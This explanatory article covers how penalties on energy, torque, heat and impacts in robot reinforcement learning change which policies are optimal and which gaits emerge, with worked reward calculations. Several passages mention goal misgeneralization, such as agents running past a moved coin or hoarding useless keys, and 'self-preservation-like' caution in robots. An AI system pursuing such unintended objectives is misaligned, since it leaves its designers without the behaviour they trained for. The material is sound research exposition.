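# How penalties on energy use, motor strain and sensor limits shape what robots learn to pursue

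## What are internal cost signals, and what counts as a learned goal?

An internal cost signal is a number that a training program computes from measurements of a robot's own body and subtracts from the robot's reward. It may reflect the power the motors draw, the torque in the joints, the heat in a motor, the force of a footstep or how close a sensor is to the end of its range. Engineers add these costs so that robots trained by trial and error use less energy and don't damage themselves. The costs also compete with the task, because a robot penalized for every movement can learn to move less instead of more efficiently.

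### How a robot learns to walk

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions with good consequences become more likely. For a four-legged robot, the task might be to walk at whatever velocity an operator sets with a joystick. At each time step, the program receives an *observation*, a list of numbers describing the robot and its surroundings, and outputs an *action*. The learned rule for choosing actions from observations is the *policy*, which is almost always a neural network. The score for a single time step is the *reward*.

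*Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) specifies this task in full for several robots, including the Unitree A1, a small commercial quadruped. The A1's policy runs fifty times a second. Its observation has 235 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the commanded velocity, the positions and speeds of the twelve joints, the previous action, and a scan of the ground's height. Its action is a target position for each joint. A simpler controller converts each target into motor torque, applying more torque the further the joint is from its target.

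One attempt at the task is an *episode*. It ends when time runs out, or earlier if the robot falls. An early ending is a *termination*, and after it no more reward or cost counts. Training tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over the episode with later ones counted less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number slightly below 1. Sabatini and colleagues set it to 0.99 when they train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for legged robots. At fifty steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1%. Discounting therefore gives little weight to slow consequences. A motor can take minutes to overheat, so the overheating has almost no effect on the return of the steps that caused it.

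Nearly all of this happens in simulation, where Sabatini and colleagues run 8,192 copies of the robot at once. Engineers then load the finished policy onto the real machine, which is called sim-to-real transfer. This transfer can go wrong because simulators leave things out. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, give the example of motors that respond differently to the same command once they have warmed up. They also describe a simulated humanoid rewarded only for moving forward, which often learns to vibrate its joints at high frequency and glide along the floor. That motion is no use on hardware. Engineers add body costs partly to prevent problems like these.

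### The reward as a task minus its costs

The common recipe, according to Ha and colleagues, is a weighted sum:

reward = task term − w₁ · cost₁ − w₂ · cost₂ − …

Each w is a *penalty weight*, which sets how much one unit of a cost counts against the task. These are the terms that Sabatini and colleagues use for the A1:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded horizontal velocity | 1.5 |
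| Matching the commanded turning rate | 0.75 |
| Time the feet spend in the air | 0.01 |
| Vertical velocity of the body, squared | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch rate, squared | −0.05 |
| Joint torque, squared | −0.0002 |
| Joint acceleration, squared | −0.00000025 |
| Change of action, squared | −0.01 |

The first two rows are the task. The third is a *shaping reward*, a term that guides learning towards a behaviour beyond what the task asks for (here, lifting the feet instead of dragging them). Some shaping rewards provably leave the best policy unchanged, but an arbitrary extra term may change it.

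The weights are hard to interpret until they are multiplied by the quantities they scale. The velocity term is 1.5 · exp(−error²/0.25), with the error in metres per second. The reward per step is 1.5 for perfect tracking, 0.55 for an error of half a metre per second, and 0.03 for standing still under a command to walk at one metre per second. If every joint exerts 10 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 1,200 and the penalty is 0.24. Doubling the torque quadruples the penalty to 0.96, which cancels most of the reward for perfect tracking. The weight on acceleration is tiny only because squared accelerations are large numbers.

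Designers generally want the costs to influence learning less than the task rewards do. In a typical example, *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) uses weights that are whole powers of ten and keeps each regularising term one to two orders of magnitude below the task rewards. Finding the balance is still laborious, according to Ha and colleagues.

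### The common costs

In the formulas below, τ is joint torque, ω joint speed, α joint acceleration, a the action, T motor temperature, and Δv the change in a foot's vertical velocity between two simulation steps. Sums run over the joints, motors or feet.

| Cost | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical power | Σ τω | Spend less energy on movement |
| Squared torque | Σ τ² | Reduce motor heat and strain |
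| Joint acceleration | Σ α² | Prevent vibration |
| Change of action | Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² | Smooth the commands |
| Joint limits | Σ (distance past a soft limit) | Keep joints off their end stops |
| Motor temperature | Σ max(0, dT/dt − k(T_max − T)) | Slow the heating near a threshold |
| Impact | Σ min(Δv², cap) | Soften and quieten footfalls |

A penalty on squared torque captures energy use that a penalty on mechanical power misses. A robot holding a deep crouch does no mechanical work because its joints are not moving, but current still flows through the motors and heats them. *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) therefore adds the two terms together, with separate coefficients for heat loss and mechanical power. Mechanical power (τω, torque times joint velocity) is negative when a motor brakes a moving joint, so a plain sum rewards the policy for braking,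 as if all that energy went back into the battery. Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots*, count only the positive part when they report their robot's mechanical cost of transport, which is power divided by weight and speed. In training they also penalise squared torque, to save energy and protect the actuators from damage.

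The temperature formula comes from *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), which describes a walking robot of the Disney snowman. The robot's small neck motors, which hold up a heavy head inside a costume, kept overheating. Temperature changes too slowly for a simple penalty on hot motors to teach the robot much. The formula instead penalizes the *rate* of heating, so the penalty comes within moments of the torque that caused it. The permitted rate shrinks as the motor nears its threshold T_max, and above the threshold the motor has to cool.

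The researchers also added the impact cost, to make footsteps quieter. They capped it because the simulator sometimes produces enormous velocity jumps at contact, which disrupt learning. Once a landing reaches the cap, hitting the ground harder adds no further penalty.

### Reward, observation and hardware limit

Motor temperature can affect a robot's behaviour as a penalty in the reward, a reading in the observation, or a limit built into the hardware. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combines all three on one A1 quadruped. The policy reads the temperatures of the twelve motors, the training reward includes a heating penalty with a threshold of 60 °C, and overheat protection stops the robot regardless of the policy's output. With a 3 kg load and a commanded speed of one metre per second, a policy trained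 without the heating penalty triggered that protection after about seven minutes, when the front-left knee motor overheated. The policy trained with the penalty walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out.

A penalty can apply to a quantity the robot does not observe. Sabatini and colleagues penalize the A1 for torque, which is not among its 235 inputs. The network can roughly estimate torque from the last target and the joint's position and speed, all of which it receives. Temperature, however, depends on minutes of past effort, so a policy without a temperature reading cannot treat a hot motor differently from a cool one. A heat penalty could therefore teach it only to limit effort all the time.

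Some designers add penalties to the reward for reaching hardware limits. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) subtracts 100 for each joint at its position limit and 10 for each joint at its speed limit, while perfect velocity tracking adds 5. One joint at its position limit for a single step, a fiftieth of a second, would cancel the reward from twenty steps of perfect tracking. The physical stop limits the joint even without the penalty, but the penalty teaches the policy to stay away from the stop.

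Ha and colleagues note that large impacts can damage a force-torque sensor or saturate it, which means that the reading has reached the end of the sensor's range and no longer changes as the force increases. A policy that relies on a saturated sensor cannot distinguish a hard impact from a harder one, and a cost computed from the same reading stops growing.

### What remains after training

The reward normally disappears when training ends, while the observations and the hardware limits remain. Müller and colleagues freeze the policy networks before they put them on Olaf's on-board computer. From then on each step is a single pass of numbers through the network. Nothing on the robot adds up torque penalties, and nothing would change in the policy if it did. (Robots that go on learning after deployment are the exception, and Sabatini and colleagues are working towards them.)

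Any aversion a deployed robot has to hard footfalls lies in the network weights that training produced, and treading softly does not spare the robot a penalty. Two essays from the AI alignment community make this point about trained models in general. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* compares training to breeding dogs by selecting those that happen to sit on command, without ever giving them a treat. *Reward is not the optimization target* compares reward to a chisel that shapes the network. The chisel fits robot training better, since PPO repeatedly adjusts one network rather than selecting among many. Under either comparison, a torque penalty does not prove that the finished policy aims for low torque. The policy may have learned a particular gait that happens to need little.

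A *learned goal* therefore has to be defined by behaviour, as the outcome a policy keeps steering towards when circumstances differ from those of training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) likewise distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the policy appears to pursue in a new environment. The two can differ, as when an agent trained to fetch a coin at the end of each game level runs to the end even after the coin has moved.

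In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measure what a trained agent pursues. They put it in mazes with two objects, many of which are unfamiliar, and count how often it reaches each one first over 100 episodes. They then use these counts to fit a score for each object. The scores predict which object the agent chooses more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Training did not require such consistency, which is a decent reason to call these choices preferences and not just reflexes.

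An equivalent test for a walking robot would change the load, the floor or the strength of a leg. If the policy then finds different movements that still keep the motors cool, and gives up speed to do so, keeping cool is a reasonable candidate for a learned goal. If it repeats its old gait and the motors overheat, it had learned a gait rather than the goal of keeping cool. Meeting this definition doesn't imply that the robot has feelings or awareness. The definition can also be misapplied, because several goals can fit the same behaviour until somebody finds a situation where they would produce different behaviour.

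### Four explanations of a cautious robot

Suppose an A1 robot is commanded to walk at one metre per second but stands still at the foot of a slope. At least four things could explain this, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that the robot has learned to protect itself.

The penalty may have changed which policy is best. With the A1 weights above, and ignoring the smaller terms, walking earns 1.47 more per step than standing before the torque penalty. If standing takes 10 newton-metres in each joint, walking stops being worthwhile once it takes about 27, which is a lot. But if the torque weight were ten times larger, the break-even point would fall to about 13. A robot that stands still under that reward has learned the policy that maximizes it, so more training will not help.

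A small change to a reward function can greatly change the best policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves this for an abstract agent rather than a robot. The agent reaches a large reward by passing through an intermediate state that carries a penalty of 1 per step, and then waits a very long time before it can try again. If a designer adds a bonus for the intermediate state, worth only a twentieth of the large reward, the best policy is to stay there forever, which is the worst possible result under the original reward function. Avoiding damage is likewise a means to walking, so a designer who rewards a robot for it directly runs a similar risk.

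Walking may also still earn the most reward, but learning stopped improving before the robot found it. The velocity term is nearly flat far from the commanded speed, so going from a standstill to a shuffle of 0.1 metres per second gains only 0.03 per step. If the shuffle raises squared torque by more than about 13% over standing, the added penalty exceeds that gain, and the algorithm pushes the policy back towards stillness. Standing is then a *local optimum*, a behaviour that no small change improves although a quite different one would earn more. Starting training from a policy that already walks would test this. If the policy keeps walking and earns a higher return than standing, the reward did not cause the failure.

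Caution that made sense in one situation can also spread to others. For example, if a robot's motors overheated in training when it climbed slopes with heavy loads, it may now move cautiously on every slope, loaded or not. This is *learned avoidance*, staying away from a whole class of situations because some of them carried a penalty. The result is *conservatism*, which means giving up performance to keep a cost low where the cost poses no threat. Qian and colleagues report what looks like conservatism in their heat-trained A1, which keeps to cautious postures even when its motors are cool. An overly conservative robot would earn more training reward if it were bolder, unlike a robot with a changed optimum.

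Finally, protecting the body may serve the task. Even without body costs, a fall ends the episode. With perfect tracking worth 2.25 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a fall forfeits up to 225 units of future reward, so a policy can learn to avoid slopes where it tends to fall without any penalty on torque, heat or impact. This is one source of *self-preservation-like behaviour*, which is any behaviour that protects the robot's body or its continued operation, whatever produces it. Such caution need not fade when a fall no longer hurts the task. Langosco and colleagues saw a similar persistence in agents trained to open chests with keys. In levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept gathering keys they had no use for.

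## When does a cost change what the best policy is?

A penalty changes the best policy only if it lowers some policies' returns more than others'. Subtracting 5 from every policy's return would not change their ranking, and neither would doubling every reward. But a torque penalty usually lowers the return for walking more than the return for standing still. Whether the difference is enough to make standing the best policy depends on the penalty's weight, its formula and the commanded speed.

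### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Designers often want to guide learning without altering its result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of shaping reward allows this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as minus the distance to a goal. Whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

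F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in the return. This is *potential-based shaping*. To see why it leaves the best policy alone, add up the extra rewards over an episode, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later potential, so the sum telescopes. After T steps, all that remains is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and discounting shrinks the first of these terms towards zero as T grows. Therefore

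return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀)

A policy has no influence over the state it starts in, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking stays the same. (If an episode can end early, the potential of the final state has to be zero. Otherwise a policy could gain by choosing where to end it.)

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the theorem with a bicycle that has to pass through a line of positions to reach a goal worth 100. Each move earns −1. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. Going forward and then back now earns 2 − 1 = 1, and without discounting the bicycle can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 at each position, moving back loses the 3 that moving forward gained, so the round trip earns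 −2, as it did originally. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this problem occurred. An agent learning to ride a bicycle got rewards for driving towards a goal, with no penalty for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, except one that only rescales the whole reward. A small torque penalty may still leave a particular robot's behaviour nearly unchanged, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

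### Why an energy penalty does not cancel

The discounted total of a torque penalty is −w(Στ₀² + γΣτ₁² + γ²Στ₂² + …), where each Σ runs over the joints at one time step. Every term is negative or zero, so later terms can't cancel earlier ones. Suppose one robot stands for ten seconds while another walks a lap and returns to the same pose. A potential-based reward gives both the same total because they start and finish in the same states at the same times. A torque penalty penalizes each robot for the torque it used in between.

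A possible objection is that energy use *is* a difference between two states, namely the battery's charge before and after a step. Suppose the charge b is part of the state, and the potential is w·b. The shaping reward then works out as

F = −w(b − b′) − (1 − γ)wb′

The first part is an ordinary energy penalty. The second part is a small penalty at each step for the energy still in the robot's battery. If the episode never ends, these later penalties exactly offset the benefit of saving energy. An ordinary energy penalty lacks the second part, so saving energy does increase a policy's total reward.

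### Potential-based rewards on a humanoid

The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy, which it may not do on a real robot's task. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested how much the theory helps in practice. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run, with its arms fixed and the policy controlling its ten leg joints. The baseline reward combined velocity tracking with penalties for torque, jerky commands, exceeding limits and falling. They added three shaping rewards, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. One version gave these rewards directly at every step. Another used the same functions as potentials, so it rewarded only improvement.

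The researchers ran each version ten times and compared them on the baseline reward alone. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but its results were more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, against 1.905 with direct shaping and 2.025 with no shaping. It was also much less sensitive to the shaping weights when they varied these from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. With large direct weights, the policies learned to increase the shaping reward even when this reduced the baseline reward. Rewarding a fixed upright posture was particularly harmful, since a running body naturally sways and banks.

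The robots' height shows the same influence at the tuned weights. With direct shaping, body height averaged 0.596 metres, close to the designers' hand-picked target. With potential-based shaping, it averaged 0.639 metres. The designers meant the height term as guidance, but in its direct form it largely determined how high the body was.

Jeon and colleagues had to depart from the theorem to get these results. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so they set it to 1 there and left it at 0.99 elsewhere in the algorithm. They acknowledge that policy invariance is "technically sacrificed" as a result. The change leaves an extra term of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) in the reward, which is one per cent of the direct reward.

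They also kept the torque penalty as an ordinary penalty in all three versions. Making it potential-based would, in theory, have removed any lasting incentive to use less torque.

### Standing or walking under an energy penalty

A worked example shows how an energy penalty can make standing still the best policy. The tracking reward is exp(−error²/0.25). *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used this reward for the four-legged robot ANYmal, and Sabatini and colleagues still use it, with a larger weight, for the A1. The power figures are invented. Walking at 1 m/s draws 200 watts, walking at 0.3 m/s draws 120, and standing draws 50. If the robot keeps to one behaviour and never falls, we can compare behaviours by their reward for a single step.

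Walking exactly as commanded earns a tracking reward of 1. Standing still under a command of 1 m/s earns exp(−4), or 0.018. Under a command of 0.3 m/s it earns exp(−0.36), or 0.70, because the error is small. The penalty weight at which standing and walking earn the same is

break-even weight = tracking reward gained by walking ÷ extra power drawn by walking

For the fast command this is 0.982/150, or about 0.0065 per watt. For the slow command it is 0.302/70, or about 0.0043. A weight of 0.005 lies between the two:

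| Command | Behaviour | Tracking reward | Power | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | Walk | 1.00 | 200 W | 0.00 |
| 1 m/s | Stand | 0.02 | 50 W | −0.23 |
| 0.3 m/s | Walk | 1.00 | 120 W | 0.40 |
| 0.3 m/s | Stand | 0.70 | 50 W | 0.45 |

The best policy walks when the command is fast and stands when it is slow. As the designer raises the penalty's weight, the robot starts ignoring slow commands before fast ones. A designer who tests the robot only at 1 m/s would see nothing wrong. Potential-based shaping could not fix the problem, because standing would still be the best response to slow commands.

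Slow walking also takes more energy per metre: 400 joules at the lower speed in the example, compared with 200 at the higher one. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) reports a milder pattern in trained policies tested over 100 metres of flat ground at various speeds. At high speeds, policies trained to track a velocity used about as much squared torque per metre as policies trained to reach a position. At low speeds, the velocity-tracking policies used more, apparently because holding the body at a constant velocity takes extra effort.

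Besides tracking the command perfectly or standing still, the robot can walk slightly slower than commanded. If power rises linearly between the two walking speeds, the best policy at a penalty weight of 0.005 is to walk about 0.07 m/s below the commanded speed. This loses only 2% of the tracking reward, because the exponential is nearly flat around zero error. Including this option raises the break-even weights slightly, to about 0.0068 and 0.0046, and the robot still stops following slow commands first as the weight increases.

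Extending the same line down to very low speeds shows that any positive weight changes the best policy for some commands. Walking at any speed takes at least 36 watts more than standing, while the tracking reward lost by standing still shrinks with the square of the commanded speed. When the command is slow enough, the robot therefore gets more reward by standing still. With a weight of 0.0001, this affects only commands below about 3 centimetres per second, which hardly matters.

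Weights used in practice can be just as mild. Rudin and colleagues weight squared torque at 0.00002, against 1 for velocity tracking. Counting only those two terms, walking at 1 m/s would have to add about 49,000 to the summed squared torque before standing still earned more reward. That is equivalent to raising the torque in each of twelve joints from zero to 64 newton-metres. At 0.1 m/s, 13 newton-metres per joint would be enough.

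Designers of real robots have seen similar behaviour. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small humanoid that has to adjust its feet when an operator moves its arms and shifts its centre of mass. After a minor shift, the robot is likely to stay put because moving is penalised. The designers added a penalty on tilted feet to make small corrections worthwhile.

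A robot can also stop because it might fall. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, found that a humanoid trained from scratch tended to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams, and never crossed them under the exponential tracking reward alone. They added a bonus for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed, and gave it a weight of 1.5, compared with 2.0 for velocity tracking. The robot can earn the full bonus while slowing down to cross an obstacle, but not while standing still.

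The same bonus would help with energy costs. Adding it to the worked example in the same proportion (0.75 against a tracking reward of 1) raises the break-even weight to about 0.012 for the fast command and 0.015 for the slow one. Slow commands are no longer the first to fail, because the bonus is as large for a slow walk as for a fast one. The bonus works by changing the best policy, which a potential-based reward could not do.

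### How the form of a cost sets the form of the controller

A cost on effort affects how a robot moves as well as whether it moves. The theory uses the *value function*, which gives the return that the best policy would earn from each state. Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Value Iteration in Continuous Actions, States and Time*, consider machines whose motion changes in proportion to the motor command u, as robot dynamics often do when u is a torque. At each moment, the best command is the one that maximises

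p·u − g(u)

Here g is the cost of the command, and p is the rate at which value rises per unit of command. It comes from the *value gradient*, the direction in which a change of state increases value fastest. The form of g then determines the form of the best controller:

| Cost g(u) | Best command |
|---|---|
| None | Full force, in the direction given by the sign of p |
| c·\|u\| | Zero while p is between −c and c, otherwise full force |
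| ½c·u² | p/c, up to the motor's limit |

With no penalty on effort, even a tiny gain in value justifies full force, so the motor switches between its two extremes, which engineers call *bang-bang control*. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) derives the same result and shows that a penalty proportional to |u|, the size of the command, adds an "off" setting between the extremes. A quadratic penalty gives graded commands, proportional to the value gradient. The first bit of effort adds almost no penalty and each further bit adds more, so the controller stops increasing effort when the next bit would add more penalty than value.

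A larger c weakens every command. Suppose the motor's range is −1 to 1 and p varies between −2 and 2. With c = 2, the controller uses the whole range, but with c = 10, its commands stay between −0.2 and 0.2. This calculation is approximate because changing the cost also changes the value function. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021) warns against raising a quadratic cost until the commands stay within the motor's limits, because this makes the controller too conservative. It recommends a cost that rises steeply only near the limits, so that the best command levels off smoothly as it approaches full force and moderate commands are penalized only lightly.

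This theory applies only roughly to walking robots, because their actions are usually target joint positions rather than torques, and contact with the ground complicates their dynamics. It still helps to distinguish the common costs. Squared torque is a quadratic cost and favours graded effort. A penalty on the absolute value of mechanical power is proportional to torque at a given joint speed, so it can suppress small efforts altogether. The standing robot in the worked example also ignores small commands, but it does so because walking at any speed takes a minimum of extra power.

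### Tests on a pendulum and a quadruped

Seyde and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated tasks. They took four reinforcement learning algorithms whose policies normally choose from a continuous range of actions, and changed the output so that the policies could choose only the minimum or maximum for each motor. These bang-bang policies generally did about as well as the ordinary ones on standard benchmarks. The ordinary policies had also mostly learned to use extreme actions, especially on tasks without an action penalty.

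The clearest test was swinging up a pendulum, a task small enough to calculate the best action in every state. It compared a bang-bang policy, which can only push at full strength in either direction, with an ordinary policy, which can also push gently. Without an action cost, both came close to the calculated optimum, and the bang-bang policy learned faster. With a quadratic cost, the ordinary policy received more reward, because the bang-bang policy incurred the full cost even when the pendulum was upright. The calculation confirms that the cost changed the best policy itself, whatever effect it also had on learning.

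The researchers trained a two-legged walker and a quadruped to walk, penalising large actions, abrupt changes between actions, or both. The quadruped's actions became smaller and smoother. The researchers then tested the trained policies with slower control, noise, and delayed, stuck or missing sensor readings, and found them only slightly more robust than policies trained without the penalties. The quadruped also scored lower on the original task reward. The penalties may have changed which policy was best, but poorer learning could also have lowered the score. It is hard to tell which happened because nobody can calculate the best policy for a quadruped, as they can for a pendulum.

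In another of their experiments, an action penalty obstructed learning without making inaction optimal. They gave up to 1 per step, only for good performance, and subtracted up to 0.5 per step for effort, so solving the task could leave a net reward of 0.5 per step even at full effort. The ordinary policies still failed to solve the tasks and learned to minimise effort, with a return of zero. The bang-bang policies could not reduce their effort, so they kept exploring and solved the tasks. Doing nothing was a local optimum, and a smaller penalty early in training might have been enough to avoid it.

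### When a changed optimum is the aim

Torque and smoothness penalties, which robotics papers often list under "reward shaping", can change which policy is best. They lack the potential-based form that would guarantee an unchanged best policy, and the best policy did change in the pendulum test.

Many designers would say they want a cost to change the best policy. Rudin and colleagues added penalties on torque, acceleration and changes of target to get "smoother, more natural motion". Lutter and colleagues include an action cost so that bang-bang control will not be optimal, and Seyde and colleagues note that such control can damage real machines. A reward for velocity alone gives two equally fast gaits the same score, even if one wears out the gearbox. That reward omits something the designer cares about, so preserving its best policy would be a poor aim.

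This is a good reason to use body costs, but it doesn't justify every change they cause. A single penalty weight can make a robot walk more smoothly and also make it ignore commands below 0.3 m/s, and a designer who wants the first change may not want the second. The designer can catch this before training by doing the break-even calculation with rough estimates of the power the robot draws when standing and when walking. The slowest command is the most important one to check.

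## What do robots learn when energy use is penalised?

An energy penalty too weak to make standing still the best policy can still change how a robot walks. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, gave the best-known demonstration. Hoyt and Taylor had suggested in 1981 that horses change gait to save energy, and Fu and colleagues tested whether an energy penalty would lead a robot to similar gaits. They trained the A1 with no programmed leg movements and a short reward:

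reward = −20·|v − v\*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04·Στω + 20·v\*

Here v is the forward speed and v\* is the target speed. The reward combines a term for tracking the target speed, a term for mechanical power (Στω), and a constant bonus for every step without a fall.

Standing still under this reward earns about zero, because the tracking penalty cancels the bonus and motionless joints do no mechanical work. Perfect tracking earns 20·v\* minus 0.04 times the power, so walking earns more than standing still if it uses less than 500 joules per metre. The trained policies used between 31 and 91. Even so, the robot first learned to stand still, about 500 rounds into a 15,000-round training run, and only then began to move. The tracking term may have helped it past this stage, since each equal increase in speed towards the target adds the same reward, whereas the exponential tracking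 reward in the previous section barely changes near a standstill.

### The gaits that emerged

Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three speeds and compared it with a conventional controller that follows a programmed gait:

| Target speed | Learned gait | Energy per metre | Conventional controller | Speed of the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot at a time | 30.7 J | 87.0 J | 0.396 m/s |
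| 0.9 m/s | Trot, diagonal legs together | 41.2 J | 77.2 J | 0.914 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, all four feet together | 90.7 J | 93.9 J | 1.714 m/s |

The energy figures come from simulation. On the real A1, the researchers found that the speed and footfall order matched the simulation, but they did not measure energy use. The conventional controller is also fairly easy to beat, since it does not optimise the swing of the legs for energy.

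Policies trained without the energy term tapped the ground at high frequency, which can burn out real motors. With the energy term, all ten training runs on flat ground still ended in tilted, unstable gaits. Regular gaits appeared only when the training ground had small random bumps, which encouraged the robot to lift its feet higher. On rougher ground, its steps became irregular.

A single policy trained for all speeds never learned to bounce. It trotted at high speed, although trotting uses more energy than bouncing at that speed. This was probably because learning several gaits at once was too hard. The researchers solved the problem by first training the policy to imitate the three specialised policies.

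### Energy per metre instead of per second

One weight has trouble covering a range of speeds, because power rises steeply with speed. The A1's bounce took about twelve times as much power as its walk, but only three times as much energy per metre. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, therefore based their energy term on distance. They trained a single policy for the Unitree Go1, a successor to the A1, with this addition to the tracking reward:

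energy reward = α · exp(−Σ|τω| / (1000·|v| + 500·|turning rate|))

When the robot walks straight, the fraction is its energy per metre divided by 1,000 joules. Dividing energy per metre by the robot's weight instead gives the cost of transport, which can be used to compare robots of different sizes.

The policy changed the real Go1's gait as the commanded speed rose. The robot moved one foot at a time up to about 0.4 m/s, then stepped with diagonal pairs of legs, with all four feet on the ground at moments between steps. From 1.1 m/s it trotted without those moments, and from 1.7 m/s all four feet briefly left the ground between steps.

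The weight α had to be comparable to the tracking reward, which is at most 1 for forward speed. With α at 0, the robot bounced on all four feet at every speed. A weight of 0.5 had little effect, while a weight of 1 produced the gaits above. The same settings worked for a simulated ANYmal, a much heavier robot. At 1.5, the Go1 stopped moving when the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 m/s.

The form of the reward helps explain why α = 1 is a safe choice. Under a fast command, perfect tracking earns 1 plus some energy reward, while standing still earns almost nothing for tracking and at most α for energy. If α is 1 or less, standing still can't earn more than perfect tracking, however much energy walking takes. At α = 1.5 it can, but only if walking takes more than about 1,100 joules per metre, twelve times what the similar-sized A1 needed for its bouncing gait (though the A1's figure counts braking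 as a gain, which makes it look lower). The Go1 probably stopped because training had not found a good fast gait, not because stopping was optimal.

This failure affected fast commands, while the penalty on energy per second in the previous section's example affected slow ones first. A designer should therefore test both ends of the speed range.

Dividing power by speed gives energy per metre, which becomes very large near a standstill even when the robot uses little power. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (Jia, Roche and How, 2026) handles this by treating any speed below 0.3 m/s as 0.3 m/s. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) divides by the square of the commanded speed plus one. The robot can't change the command, so it can't reduce this penalty by going faster than commanded.

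A robot may change gait to avoid falling, even when the new gait uses more energy. In *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024) trained a four-legged A1 robot to cross a row of gaps. At the first gap it switched from a trot to a pronk, a jump with all four legs together, and its cost of transport rose from 0.84 to 0.93. The switch kept it from falling, whereas a policy restricted to trotting succeeded only 13% of the time. In simulation, the researchers also tried 64 combinations of weights for avoiding falls, saving energy and limiting foot forces. When the weight for avoiding falls was low, every policy with any energy penalty stood still.

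### How much accuracy a saving costs

Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the weight of an energy penalty and kept the rest of the reward fixed. Solo12 is a small open-source quadruped. The penalty estimates the power that its motors lose to friction and to heat in their windings. Each policy ran in simulation for five seconds at a commanded 1.5 m/s, the fastest speed in training:

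| Penalty weight | Power | Velocity error | Body height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 W | 0.079 m/s (7.9%) | 0.23 m |
| 0.1 | 16.2 W | 0.083 m/s (8.3%) | 0.23 m |
| 1 | 13.7 W | 0.092 m/s (9.2%) | 0.24 m |
| 2 | 12.0 W | 0.121 m/s (12.1%) | 0.24 m |
| 3 | 11.0 W | 0.141 m/s (14.1%) | 0.24 m |
| 4 | 10.2 W | 0.145 m/s (14.5%) | 0.25 m |
| 10 | 7.7 W | 0.198 m/s (19.8%) | 0.25 m |
| 20 | 5.5 W | 0.275 m/s (27.5%) | 0.23 m |
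| Separate torque, velocity and acceleration penalties | 15.5 W | 0.122 m/s (12.2%) | 0.27 m |

(The percentages are relative to 1 m/s. Relative to the commanded speed, they would be a third smaller.)

A small energy penalty reduced power use with little loss of accuracy. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 cut power by 23% and added 0.013 m/s of tracking error. Raising it from 4 to 10 saved less power and added four times as much error. Aractingi and colleagues consider weights of 3 to 4 attractive because they save more than 30% of the power with slightly worse tracking. They report that training fails above 10, although their table includes a result for 20.

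At a penalty weight of 4, the robot used 42% less power than with no penalty. Slowing down does not explain all of this saving, because the robot would be only about 5% slower even if all the extra error came from walking too slowly. Part of the saving may come from posture. The body rose by two centimetres between weights of 0 and 10, and straighter legs need less torque to hold it up.

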